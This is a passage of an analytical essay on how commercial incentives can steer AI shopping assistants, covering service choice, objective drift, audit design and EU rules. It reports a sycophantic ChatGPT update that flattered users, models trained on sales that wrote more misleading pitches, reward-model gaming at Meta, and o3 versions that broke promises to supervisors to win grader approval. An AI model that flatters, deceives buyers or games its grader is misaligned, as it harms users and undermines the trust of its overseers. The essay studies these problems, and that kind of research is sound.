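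Banchio takes this as a reason for caution about demands for full transparency, because a fully predictable assistant would work less well. But an operator could publish its goals and the probabilities it uses without making any particular conversation predictable. The result also means that one conversation reveals little about an assistant's strategy, since a helpful assistant and a self-interested one might both vary their questions.

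### When an agent chooses the service

If a user asks an agent to book a hotel, the agent may call a service such as Expedia or Booking.com and work only from the results. The user usually doesn't see this step. Qiu and Mei call the exclusion of every other service total foreclosure. Their formula for it has the same form as the one for retrieval:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | u, c′) · P(c′ | u, c)

Here x is a hotel, u is the user's preferences, c is the original request, and c′ is the situation after the agent has called a particular service. Suppose that one small hotel is listed only on Booking.com, and that the agent picks it in 30 percent of its searches there. If the agent calls Booking.com and Expedia half the time each, the hotel's chance of a booking is 0.5 × 0.30 = 15 percent. If the agent shifts to calling Expedia 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 3 percent. As with retrieval,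 this can happen even if the agent fairly judges every hotel it sees.

An agent could develop such a habit for harmless reasons, such as one service responding faster or having a clearer description. The habit could also develop because the operator kept whichever default service brought in more commission. Memory between sessions can make it last. If an agent stores a note that the user books through Expedia, it may start there for every later trip, and Qiu and Mei point out that such a memory has no natural expiry date.

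In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), who work at Spotify, which runs its own recommendation systems, predict that services will compete more for agents' attention as people delegate more. They expect people to delegate most when they can state their preferences exactly, when an agent can check the result and when little is at stake. Booking a nonstop return flight under $500 fits these conditions much better than planning a honeymoon. The choice of service is therefore likely to be least visible in routine purchases, where each mistake costs little but mistakes could be frequent.

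Abdollahpouri and colleagues also warn that paid influence may be hard to tell from real signs of quality in the data that services send to agents. A "preferred partner" field in a hotel's data, for instance, might mean that guests rarely complain or that the hotel pays a higher commission. An agent that read the field as a sign of quality would favour hotels that paid more, although nobody had told it to.

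Neither paper measures which services real agents call, so the size of the problem is unknown. An agent could avoid much of it by calling both services and comparing the results, which would take little extra time.

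## How objectives drift towards revenue and engagement

An operator that keeps choosing default services, follow-up questions and page layouts by what they earn can end up with objective drift, a gradual shift in what it in effect optimises the product for. The shift happens through many choices based on proxy metrics. These are measures, such as clicks or continued chatting, that a team uses in place of user benefit because user benefit is hard to measure.

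An assistant's objectives can drift towards revenue and engagement when developers train a model on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings or purchases, because the model learns to write whatever earns those reactions. They can also drift when managers use A/B tests to choose between finished versions, or when software automatically adjusts a ranking or retrieval system, for example by changing the weight on predicted conversion, and keeps the settings that raise a metric.

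### How small approvals add up

Suppose a team proposes many small changes to an assistant. Each change affects revenue by R and user benefit by B. Both effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The team A/B tests each change and ships it if revenue rises.

For a change with a given R, the expected user benefit is ρ × R. Only changes with a positive R ship, and the average of the positive half of a standard normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The expected user benefit per shipped change is therefore

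E(B | R > 0) = ρ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80ρ

| Correlation | User benefit per shipped change | After 20 shipped changes | Shipped changes that harm users |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.40 | −8 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +0.5 | +0.40 | +8 | 33% |

If the correlation between a change's effects on revenue and user benefit is −0.5, it takes about 40 proposals to get 20 shipped changes. Measured in standard deviations of a single change's effect, those 20 changes together raise revenue by 16 and lower user benefit by 8 on average. A third of them help users, so examining one approval reveals little about the overall effect. But if the changes' effects are independent of one another and add up, users end up worse off about 97 percent of the time.

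The same rule does no harm on average when the correlation is zero, and it helps users when the correlation is positive. An operator can estimate the correlation only by measuring user benefit separately. The correlation may fall over time. Fixing a slow page helps users and raises sales, and a team will probably make such improvements early. Later changes are more likely to raise revenue at users' expense, as in the analyses of Expedia's rankings.

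The example is harsher than real life in some ways. A/B tests are noisy, and if the measurement error is as large as the real differences between changes, the loss per shipped change falls from 0.40 to 0.28. Teams also mostly propose changes they expect to help. If the average proposal raises user benefit by 0.40, users finish where they started. Even then, the revenue rule leaves them 8 worse off than if the team had ignored revenue over the same number of changes.

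### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real process of this kind, with engagement in place of revenue. Meta used the process to improve the language model behind the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It made 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

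For each version of its chat model, Meta collected recent conversations and asked annotators to pick the more engaging of two replies. It used their picks to train a reward model, which scores replies by predicting which ones annotators would choose. Meta then trained the chat model to write replies that scored well and compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test.

Meta measured the breadth of engagement as the share of the test's time periods in which the average user was active. It measured depth as the total amount of engagement per active user, though the paper doesn't list the actions counted as engagement. Seven of the eight deployed versions improved engagement, and the largest gains in a single test were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

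Version 12 was the exception. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent and engagement breadth hardly changed. The chat model had become better at earning high reward scores than at pleasing people. Meta now aims to keep this win rate below 65 percent. That limit protects engagement from a faulty proxy, but engagement is itself a proxy for how well the model serves users, and Meta reports no comparable test of whether more engagement left them better off.

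Training can also strengthen habits that nobody rewarded. In one experiment, Meta's engineers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the scores couldn't favour emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chat model copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages. A slight leaning towards certain products might grow in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test that.

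Meta also built models to predict whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but decided not to train the chat model directly on these predictions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none when the chat model asked an early question to clarify what they wanted. A chat model trained on these ratings could learn to flatter people and stop asking such questions. Meta still used the predictions to help select training examples.

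Users probably welcomed some of the changes. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, and by version 15 unnecessary refusals in users' chats had fallen from over 20 percent to under 5 percent. But version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a difficult maths test, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model it was built on. The lower score matters little to someone chatting for fun but would matter in a general assistant.

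The paper studies social characters rather than shopping assistants and reports no revenue, but it is good evidence that repeated training and testing can move a deployed chat product a long way towards a metric. Whether the same process would change product recommendations depends on what the operator measures.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

ChatGPT drifted towards winning users' approval at least once, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after release.

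OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The selection example assumes that effects add up, but here some changes may have been harmless separately and harmful together, so a team that tested each one in isolation could miss the problem.

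The A/B test didn't reveal the sycophancy either, because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update because those users had responded well. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A short test can record that someone enjoyed an agreeable reply, but not that they may regret the decision it encouraged a month later.

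Both training on user signals and selection by A/B test therefore went wrong in the same release. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that revenue drove the decision, and ChatGPT didn't yet carry ads. But a pleasant manner can have commercial value. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth began to slow after the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered because two updates made the model warmer and better at work tasks.

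### Training models to win sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of training models on a commercial signal. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between pairs of pitches for the same product. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a variant, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments.

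The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the table shows that the two figures come from different training methods. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which pitches misrepresented the product.

| Model | Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
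| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3 percent, compared with 50 percent in an even contest. The 14.0 percent rise in misleading pitches is a change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more in a test set of 1,024 products. In one misleading pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

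El and Zou interpret their results as a tradeoff between honesty and competitive success. The sales results only weakly support this, since Qwen's pitches became misleading more often but won only slightly more often. In their similar experiments on election messages and social media posts, harmful content usually increased along with success. But Llama's social media posts became more engaging and contained less disinformation.

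The evidence on persuasion is stronger. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people. El and Zou's models wrote openly for a seller. An assistant trained on purchases might learn the same skills while appearing to advise the buyer, but the study didn't test this.

Training could also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what earns a high score and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An automated grader scores the model's work throughout such a run.

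The researchers trained copies of the early and late versions on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the late version's choices depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

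The setting was not commercial, and a link to revenue is conjecture. If an assistant's training score depended partly on purchases, a model with this tendency might promote products even in situations its training never covered, because it predicted that the grader would approve. However, the models that companies release go through safety training, and the tendency to side with the grader grew more on some of the researchers' tests than on others.

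### Recommenders that tune themselves

Companies are also starting to automate the work of proposing and testing changes. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite parts of YouTube's video-ranking system. One agent proposes changes and tests them on past data, and another chooses the most promising for live A/B tests. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the old workflow. At that rate, testing the 40 proposals in the selection example would take less than a week.

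The agents can also change the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model learns to achieve. After searching records of user behaviour, they added a signal for whether a person is actively engaging with the site. This raised the main metric for one part of YouTube by 0.17 percent. Wang and colleagues describe the overall aim as long-term user satisfaction, but the agent's stated objective for this job was to find signals that are "highly predictive of user engagement". If something raised engagement without raising satisfaction, the new formula could still reward it. The final check would be business metrics that the paper doesn't name.

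*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that controls part of retrieval for a video service. The service divides a fixed budget among several sources of candidate videos. Every three days, a language model reviews how often people watched each source's videos and moves the budget towards the sources that did well. Its first attempt slightly increased watch time, its second made no measurable difference, and the version that Meta deployed raised viewing sessions by 0.16 percent and watch time by 0.15 percent. A person supervises the agent, but Meta intends to replace this supervision gradually with automatic limits.

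Neither system is a conversational assistant, and in both cases the company chose the goal. Azhar and colleagues note that their method works with any objective the operator sets. If the operator of a shopping assistant chose commission as the objective, the same loop would move retrieval towards the product sources that paid best, even if no person or prompt named them. The agent writes a short reason for each change, so an auditor with access would have more to examine than a set of learned weights.

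### A simulated market in which both sides learn

Sellers also adjust to whatever an assistant rewards. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a shopping platform and six sellers. The platform decides how much sellers' bids count in its ranking, which product gets a badge, and whether to show a decoy. The sellers decide how much to bid and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. Simple learning programs play all seven roles for 20,000 rounds, and each comes to favour actions that earned it more. Affonso calls the outcome "vertical tacit collusion" because firms at different levels of the market exploit the same shopping agent without communicating or making any agreement.

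The agent that buys for customers is a formula, not a language model. It scores each product as

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and is more likely to choose products with a higher U. First place adds 1.30 to the bias term and a badge adds 1.20. Affonso based the effect of position partly on Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

When the platform ranked by quality and the sellers didn't embellish, customers gained 0.303 on average, measured as the quality of what they got minus its price. When the platform and the sellers both learned, the gain fell by 37.1 percent, to 0.191. Affonso also reports that the gain fell by 27.0 percent when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6 percent when only the sellers did. Adding those changes gives an expected loss of 17.4 percent, so Affonso concludes that joint learning more than doubled the harm.

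That conclusion is doubtful. When only the platform learned, the sellers always bid zero. The platform's only income was a share of the winning seller's bid, so it earned nothing no matter what it did and had nothing to learn from. The 27.0 percent loss therefore can't have come from the platform discovering a profitable strategy.

Another problem is that, without the bias term, the agent's weights give the best product a score only about 0.05 higher than the worst, so the agent would choose almost at random. By the paper's numbers, customers would then gain about 0.14 on average, which is less than they get from the biased agent in the exploited market. The biased agent serves customers well in the fair market because it follows a ranking that puts the best product first. Affonso found that the extra harm from joint learning nearly disappeared with an unbiased agent, but such an agent wouldn't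 necessarily serve customers better.

The simulation still clearly shows how a platform can learn to sacrifice quality because doing so pays. Customers were worse off in all 100 runs in which both sides learned. Part of the loss came from ordinary paid placement, since sellers bid for prominence, but nobody told the platform how much weight to give the bids. The size of the loss is a poor guide to losses in real shops, because it depends on weights that Affonso chose to represent the strong position biases of earlier agents.

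### Whether ads make drift more likely

None of these studies and company accounts shows that revenue has caused a deployed general assistant's objectives to drift. The closest case is the update OpenAI rolled back, but the metric there was users' approval, and the rollback came within days. The claim that ads will cause such drift is inferred from companies' incentives.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes this argument to explain why Claude carries no ads. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answer, because they would give the company a reason to optimise for how long people use Claude and how often they return. It notes that the most useful conversation might be a short one. Someone who finds the right headphones after one reply sees fewer ads than someone who needs five replies.

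Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with OpenAI and ran a Super Bowl advertisement mocking ads in chatbots. According to PPC Land, Sam Altman called that advertisement "clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run ads the way it depicted. He was responding to the charge that ads would intrude on conversations, and he didn't address the pressure to prolong them. OpenAI has separately said it does not optimise for time spent.

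Subscriptions reward engagement too, because people cancel services they rarely use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI has had trouble keeping subscribers. A company in that position has a reason to make its assistant warm and habit-forming, whether or not it sells ads.

The two incentives still differ in how much revenue an extra message brings in. A few good conversations a month might be enough to keep a subscriber. If a subscriber pays a flat fee and already intends to renew, another ten messages bring in no more money, and the operator has to pay for the computing power to answer them. The same ten messages from a user who sees ads create ten more chances to show one. Ads also make some topics more valuable than others, because a conversation about headphones attracts more advertisers than one about grief.

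Another reply is that the need to keep users' trust restrains operators in the long run. An assistant that wastes people's time or recommends poor products will lose users to a competitor, and with them future income from ads and subscriptions. Some evidence suggests that competition can outweigh short-term revenue. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. But the delay was short, as OpenAI began testing ads the following February.

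The risk of losing users' trust can restrain an operator only when users notice the fault. The sycophantic update changed the tone of ordinary replies, and within days OpenAI could see a problem from early use and feedback. A gradual change to the order in which an assistant lists headphones would be much harder to spot, as promotion by order alone was in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

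## How steering can be measured, and what outside tests miss

Some changes are too small or gradual for any one user to notice, but researchers can still detect them by sending an assistant the same request many times and counting what it recommends. To measure steering, they have to compare the assistant's answers with those it would give if its operator had no commercial interest in them. *CAVEAT* could make this comparison because it used marketplaces built for the study, where the promotion could be switched off. Outside researchers can't do the same for OpenAI's assistants because they can't switch off the company's advertising business.

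Outside testers can only look for cases in which the commercial interest already differs, such as two plans, only one of which carries ads. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), most audits of real platforms face the same limit because of legal restrictions and uncooperative platforms. As a result, auditors see little of the system, struggle to build representative samples and risk drawing biased conclusions.

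### Comparing plans

The obvious test is to send the request for headphones to a free ChatGPT account, which can show ads, and to one on the Plus plan, which can't. If the recommendations differ, ads may be the cause, but the plans also differ in other ways. RESONEO found that quick answers on the free plan and slower answers on paid plans draw on almost entirely different search results. Willison complained in January that OpenAI's comparison of its plans didn't make clear how their limits on the GPT-5.2 Thinking model differed, so an auditor may not know which differences to control for.

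The users differ too. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University that gave Claude Opus 4.8 fictional customer profiles. The flights it recommended to wealthy customers cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income ones. People who pay for an assistant are probably richer on average, so stored information about them could change its recommendations even if ads have no influence. Auditors can avoid this problem by using new accounts with identical histories.

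A closer comparison is between free accounts with ads on and those with ads off. Turning ads off lowers the daily message limit and may remove some tools. This matters little if each account sends one short request a day, but it would distort a test of long conversations. The auditor also has to choose at random which accounts turn ads off, because people who turn them off themselves may want different products from those who don't.

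Even this test needs a lot of data, since most answers come without an ad. In Deda's sample, about 26 percent of commercial prompts to ChatGPT produced an ad. If an ad raises a product's chance of being recommended by 5 percentage points when it appears and has no effect otherwise, the average difference between the two groups of accounts is only 1.3 points. Looking only at the answers that came with an ad would bias the comparison, because the ad system picks conversations by their content, and these answers would differ from the rest even if the ads did nothing.

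### Comparing dates and countries

Auditors could also compare the same assistant before and after it gets ads. But companies keep changing their models and search systems for other reasons, which makes it hard to attribute any difference to the ads. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, an analysis by a marketing agency, is an example of how this inference can fail.

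Seer examined 206,412 ChatGPT responses for 43 brands. From 1 December 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced ads, the average response contained 10.4 citations, up from 5.7 in late November. The brands' visibility rate rose from 41.3 to 46.2 percent in December, then fell to 43.7 percent in early January and later to 37.3 percent. Seer calls this a "smoking gun" and concludes that OpenAI had been secretly preparing ChatGPT for advertising.

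ChatGPT probably changed, but these figures don't link the change to ads. The baseline covers only 17 days, and the weeks after it included the Christmas shopping season. In December, Altman also reportedly told OpenAI's staff to delay advertising and focus on improving ChatGPT. A better search system could easily have produced more citations.

Seer's explanation is also flexible enough to fit almost any data. Seer interprets the rise in visibility in December as a test, the fall in January as a way to make free exposure scarce, and a one-day jump on the day of the announcement as a possible attempt to limit the backlash. It also cites as evidence that 55.8 percent of the brands lost visibility, which is 24 of 43, but about 21 or 22 would be expected to if each brand were equally likely to go up or down. Seer's statistical tests can show that some of the averages moved, but not why.

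A comparison group without ads would have made the analysis much stronger. OpenAI expanded its ad business in stages, opening direct sales to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa on 31 August 2026. An auditor could send the same requests from a country that is about to get ads and from one that isn't, starting several weeks before the launch, and then compare how much the answers change in each. A new model released in both countries should affect both, so much of its effect would cancel out, but the effect of a local sale or a new shopping partner would not. This comparison is also getting harder to make, because ads had reached 89 countries by late October.

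### Comparing assistants

Comparing ChatGPT with Claude, which carried no ads in May 2026, reveals little about the effect of ads because assistants differ so much in other ways. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping requests to several products, including ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each. When those two both showed sources for the same request, they had no website in common in 76.7 percent of comparisons, although OpenAI and Google both sell ads.

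ChatGPT's answers to the same request also varied a great deal. Any two had only 18 percent of their products in common on average, which was not significantly different from the overlap between an answer from ChatGPT and one from Google's AI Overviews. Some of this variation was only in the names, because the count treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. An auditor who doesn't standardise names could count the same product as two different recommendations.

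Many researchers test models through an API, which software developers use, instead of the consumer products, because it lets them choose the model and its settings. But the results are a poor guide to what users see. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same request to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's API moments apart, the two shared only 12 percent of their source websites on average. Manufacturers' sites appeared more often through the API, and technology publications more often on the website. Even if the API were free of commercial influence, this difference would not show that such influence had moved ChatGPT away from manufacturers, because the website and the API may also use different models and search settings.

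### Drift that every plan shares

None of the comparisons between plans or countries can detect drift that is built into a model they all share. Suppose that a version of ChatGPT developed without regard to revenue would recommend a certain pair of headphones 20 percent of the time. After many choices between versions based partly on revenue, the rate is 25 percent, and the resulting model serves every user. If the ads themselves have no further effect, an auditor would find:

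- Free plan with ads: 20 + 5 + 0 = 25 percent
- Paid plan without ads: 20 + 5 = 25 percent

The difference is zero, although commercial interest accounts for one in five of the recommendations this product receives. Running the test a million times would not reveal this influence. The assistant would also recommend the product 25 percent of the time if the tester turned ads off on the free plan or asked from a country without ads. These tests can check whether the presence of ads changes an answer today, but not whether ad revenue has shaped the model that writes it.

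Comparisons between dates or companies include this kind of drift along with everything else that differs. The drift also has no single starting date to test around, because it builds up over many versions, some of which also improve the assistant.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked its answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or fine-tuning. Even with that access, they might not detect a drift in the answers if managers choose between finished versions of the model by revenue, because the reasons for those choices will be in the company's experiment records, not the training data.

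### How many runs a test needs

For effects that outsiders can detect, the next problem is chance. Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether ads raise a product's recommendation rate from 20 to 25 percent. The usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that the test would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The result is

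n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

or about 1,100 runs with ads and another 1,100 without. Smaller effects need far more. Detecting the diluted 1.3-point effect described above would take about 15,000 runs in each group, and a rise from 20 to 21 percent would take more than 25,000. An operator with a billion users could still earn a lot from a one-point rise.

The formula assumes that every run is independent, which repeated prompts are not. Runs in quick succession may use the same stored search results. Runs from one account may share memories, a location and a place in one of OpenAI's own A/B tests. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of runs by

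1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per account and r is the correlation between runs from the same account. If r is 0.1 and each account makes ten runs, the divisor is 1.9, and the auditor needs about 2,100 runs from 210 accounts in each group. With only 20 accounts in each group, the data would never be worth more than 200 independent runs, however often the auditor repeated the request.

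Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reduced this problem by opening a new browser session for each chatbot request, shuffling the order of requests and usually waiting about two hours between repeats. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an audit of Facebook's ad system, ran all the ads in an experiment at the same time, so that differences between morning and evening users affected every ad equally.

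Wording matters because "good headphones under $150" and "best headphones for commuting, max $150" may trigger different searches, and an effect that appears with one might not appear with the other. The auditor should therefore draw wordings at random from real requests and send each one to both groups. Location matters too, since shops and prices vary by place. If all the accounts with ads connected from Ohio and all those without ads from Texas, a difference in local stock could look like an effect of advertising. Assigning locations at random prevents this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues instead collected all their data from the Netherlands, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the results hold elsewhere.

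The auditor also has to name the product before looking at the results, because in a test of 100 products at the 5 percent significance level, about five would seem to gain or lose from ads by chance alone.

### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa published a large analysis with Ro Encarnación in August of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. They discuss it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), an October article for the Brookings Institution. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports the main figures. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes, races and ethnicities, based on the characteristics of neighbourhoods. They used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

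Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. If the pattern holds across a $50,000 difference, the odds fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent of what they were. An account that saw ads in 4 percent of its conversations would then see them in about 1.5 percent if its income were $50,000 higher.

The study doesn't explain this pattern. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer areas, the ad system may have valued the accounts differently, or the simulated users' conversations may have differed. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but they caution that their sample was too small to settle the question. Income and race varied only between accounts, so for these questions the effective sample size is closer to the 91 accounts than to the 127,000 conversations.

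Simulated accounts also miss some of the ways advertisers reach real people. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, reports that advertisers can target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or an identifier on their phone. An invented person is unlikely to be on any shop's customer list. Real volunteers would be, but their histories differ in so many ways that it would be harder to isolate the effect of income. Advertisers couldn't supply the missing data either, because OpenAI gives them only totals, such as views and clicks.

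The study is good evidence about who got ads in this simulation, but it can't show whether advertising changed ChatGPT's answers. The researchers found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the response, but that finding covers only how the ads were displayed. To test whether advertising influenced the answers, they would have needed to run the same conversations on a version of ChatGPT with no ad business behind it.

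### What inside access would add

An operator can run some comparisons that outsiders can't. An auditor with access to the ranking system's features and their weights could rerun the same requests with the weight on predicted conversion set to zero, or to whatever value best predicts users' satisfaction. The auditor could then count how often the recommended headphones change. Removing one feature might not remove all the commercial influence, because other features, such as past sales, carry some of the same information.

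Experiment logs would show what happened to real users. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026), for example, reports a 20-day experiment in Microsoft Copilot in which a new system for choosing ads raised ad revenue per mille, a standard rate of ad income, by 22 percent and ad coverage by 74 percent. An auditor with the logs could check whether the new system also changed what the assistant recommended, what users bought and how much of it they returned. Later outcomes like returns matter because a bad match may not show up in a transcript, as with Li's two headphone users, who gave the same answer but wanted different things.

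The logs of many experiments would also help to show whether choosing versions by revenue harms users. The answer depends on the correlation between a change's effects on revenue and on user benefit, as the earlier example of small approvals showed. If the true correlation were −0.5 and the company measured both effects accurately, a sample of 40 proposed changes would typically give a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.7 to −0.2, which is enough to establish a conflict between revenue and user benefit. The sample has to include the changes that the company rejected, because the approved ones all raised revenue and using them alone would distort the estimate.

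Launch criteria, the rules for approving a new version, would show how much revenue is supposed to count. Managers don't always follow written rules, so an auditor should compare the criteria with the approvals in the logs. If another version would have been approved without the revenue figures, the auditor could run both versions on the same requests and measure how their answers differ.

Measuring effects that build up slowly requires tracking groups of users over a long period. A company could keep a random group of users free of ads for a year or more, while giving them the same features and message limits as everyone else. Comparing them with other users would show, for example, whether conversations about ads gradually change what ChatGPT remembers and recommends. But both groups would still use the same model, so the comparison would miss drift in the model itself. To detect that drift,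 the company would have to give another group versions of the model that it had selected without revenue data, which would be expensive because it means maintaining two products.

Outsiders may soon get some of this evidence in Europe. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this designation makes ChatGPT subject to independent audits and gives researchers rights to data.

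### Proving an effect and proving intent

Even perfect experiments could only prove that a commercial interest changed what users saw or chose. To prove that someone intended this, an investigator would need emails, design documents, records of launch meetings or testimony. For example, *Discrimination through optimization* describes how Facebook's system could skew who saw an ad while optimising its delivery, which could happen without anyone wanting that result.

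Seer's analysis infers a secret plan from a change in the data without establishing that advertising caused the change. The ChatGPT ad study is more careful, and Communicate Online stresses that the study's finding about income doesn't show that OpenAI deliberately targeted poorer people.

Internal records could also prove that a company knew its assistant's recommendations had become worse for buyers, even though it may not have intended that. For example, an experiment log might show that a new version raised revenue but left buyers less satisfied a month later, and that the team saw both results before launching it.

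## Rules and design choices that limit steering

A company does not necessarily break the law by launching a new version of its assistant that it knows earns more but leaves buyers less satisfied. Some rules apply only when a seller has paid for its place, so they don't cover steering that comes from a learned ranking or a series of A/B tests. Others apply when a practice is likely to change what people buy, or when a company misdescribes how it ranks products. The table shows the main rules in early December 2026, none of which requires an authority to prove that someone meant to steer users.

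| Rule | In force | Payment needed | What an authority has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on hidden paid ranking | Yes | Yes | A seller paid for a higher place and the operator did not disclose it |
| EU general ban on unfair practices | Yes | No | A practice falls below professional standards and is likely to distort purchases |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes; extra duties for ChatGPT start at the end of December | No | A large service failed to assess or reduce a risk, or to offer a required option |
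| EU Digital Markets Act | Yes, for designated services | No | A designated company ranked its own products more favourably than others' |
| EU competition law | Yes | No | A dominant company's conduct could shut out competitors |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | No, proposed in November | No | A screen design is likely to manipulate users or distort purchases |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Yes | No | A claim or omission that matters to buyers is likely to mislead them |

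### Paid ranking and ranking factors in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's main law on how companies may sell to consumers. Since 2022 it has required companies that show product search results to disclose ads and any payment made specifically for a higher rank. The payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission that a merchant accepts in return for a better position, but a listing fee that is the same for every merchant does not count. The requirement therefore does not cover a retrieval system that has learned to favour products with high conversion rates, however much the operator earns from it.

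The directive's general ban is broader, covering practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to choose something they otherwise wouldn't. This test is close to the definition of steering as a causal effect, and it could apply to a layout that nobody designed to mislead.

In practice, such a case would be hard to win. In an experiment by the researchers Zac and Gal, 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who used an AI chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, but the products they bought had similar ratings. The increase was largest, at more than €1 on average, with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to push more expensive products. Zac and Gal argue that consumer law is mainly suited to false claims, omissions and recognisable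 ads, while these chatbots influenced people through which products they mentioned and how they described them, which doesn't require saying anything untrue.

EU law also requires operators to publish their main ranking factors and how important each one is, though not the exact weights. The 2005 directive imposes this duty on sites that compare products from different traders. It exempts search engines because they have a similar duty under the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing that regulation. The Commission now classes ChatGPT as a search engine, so if the regulation is repealed and the exemption stays, ChatGPT's search could be free of both duties.

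### Duties for the largest services

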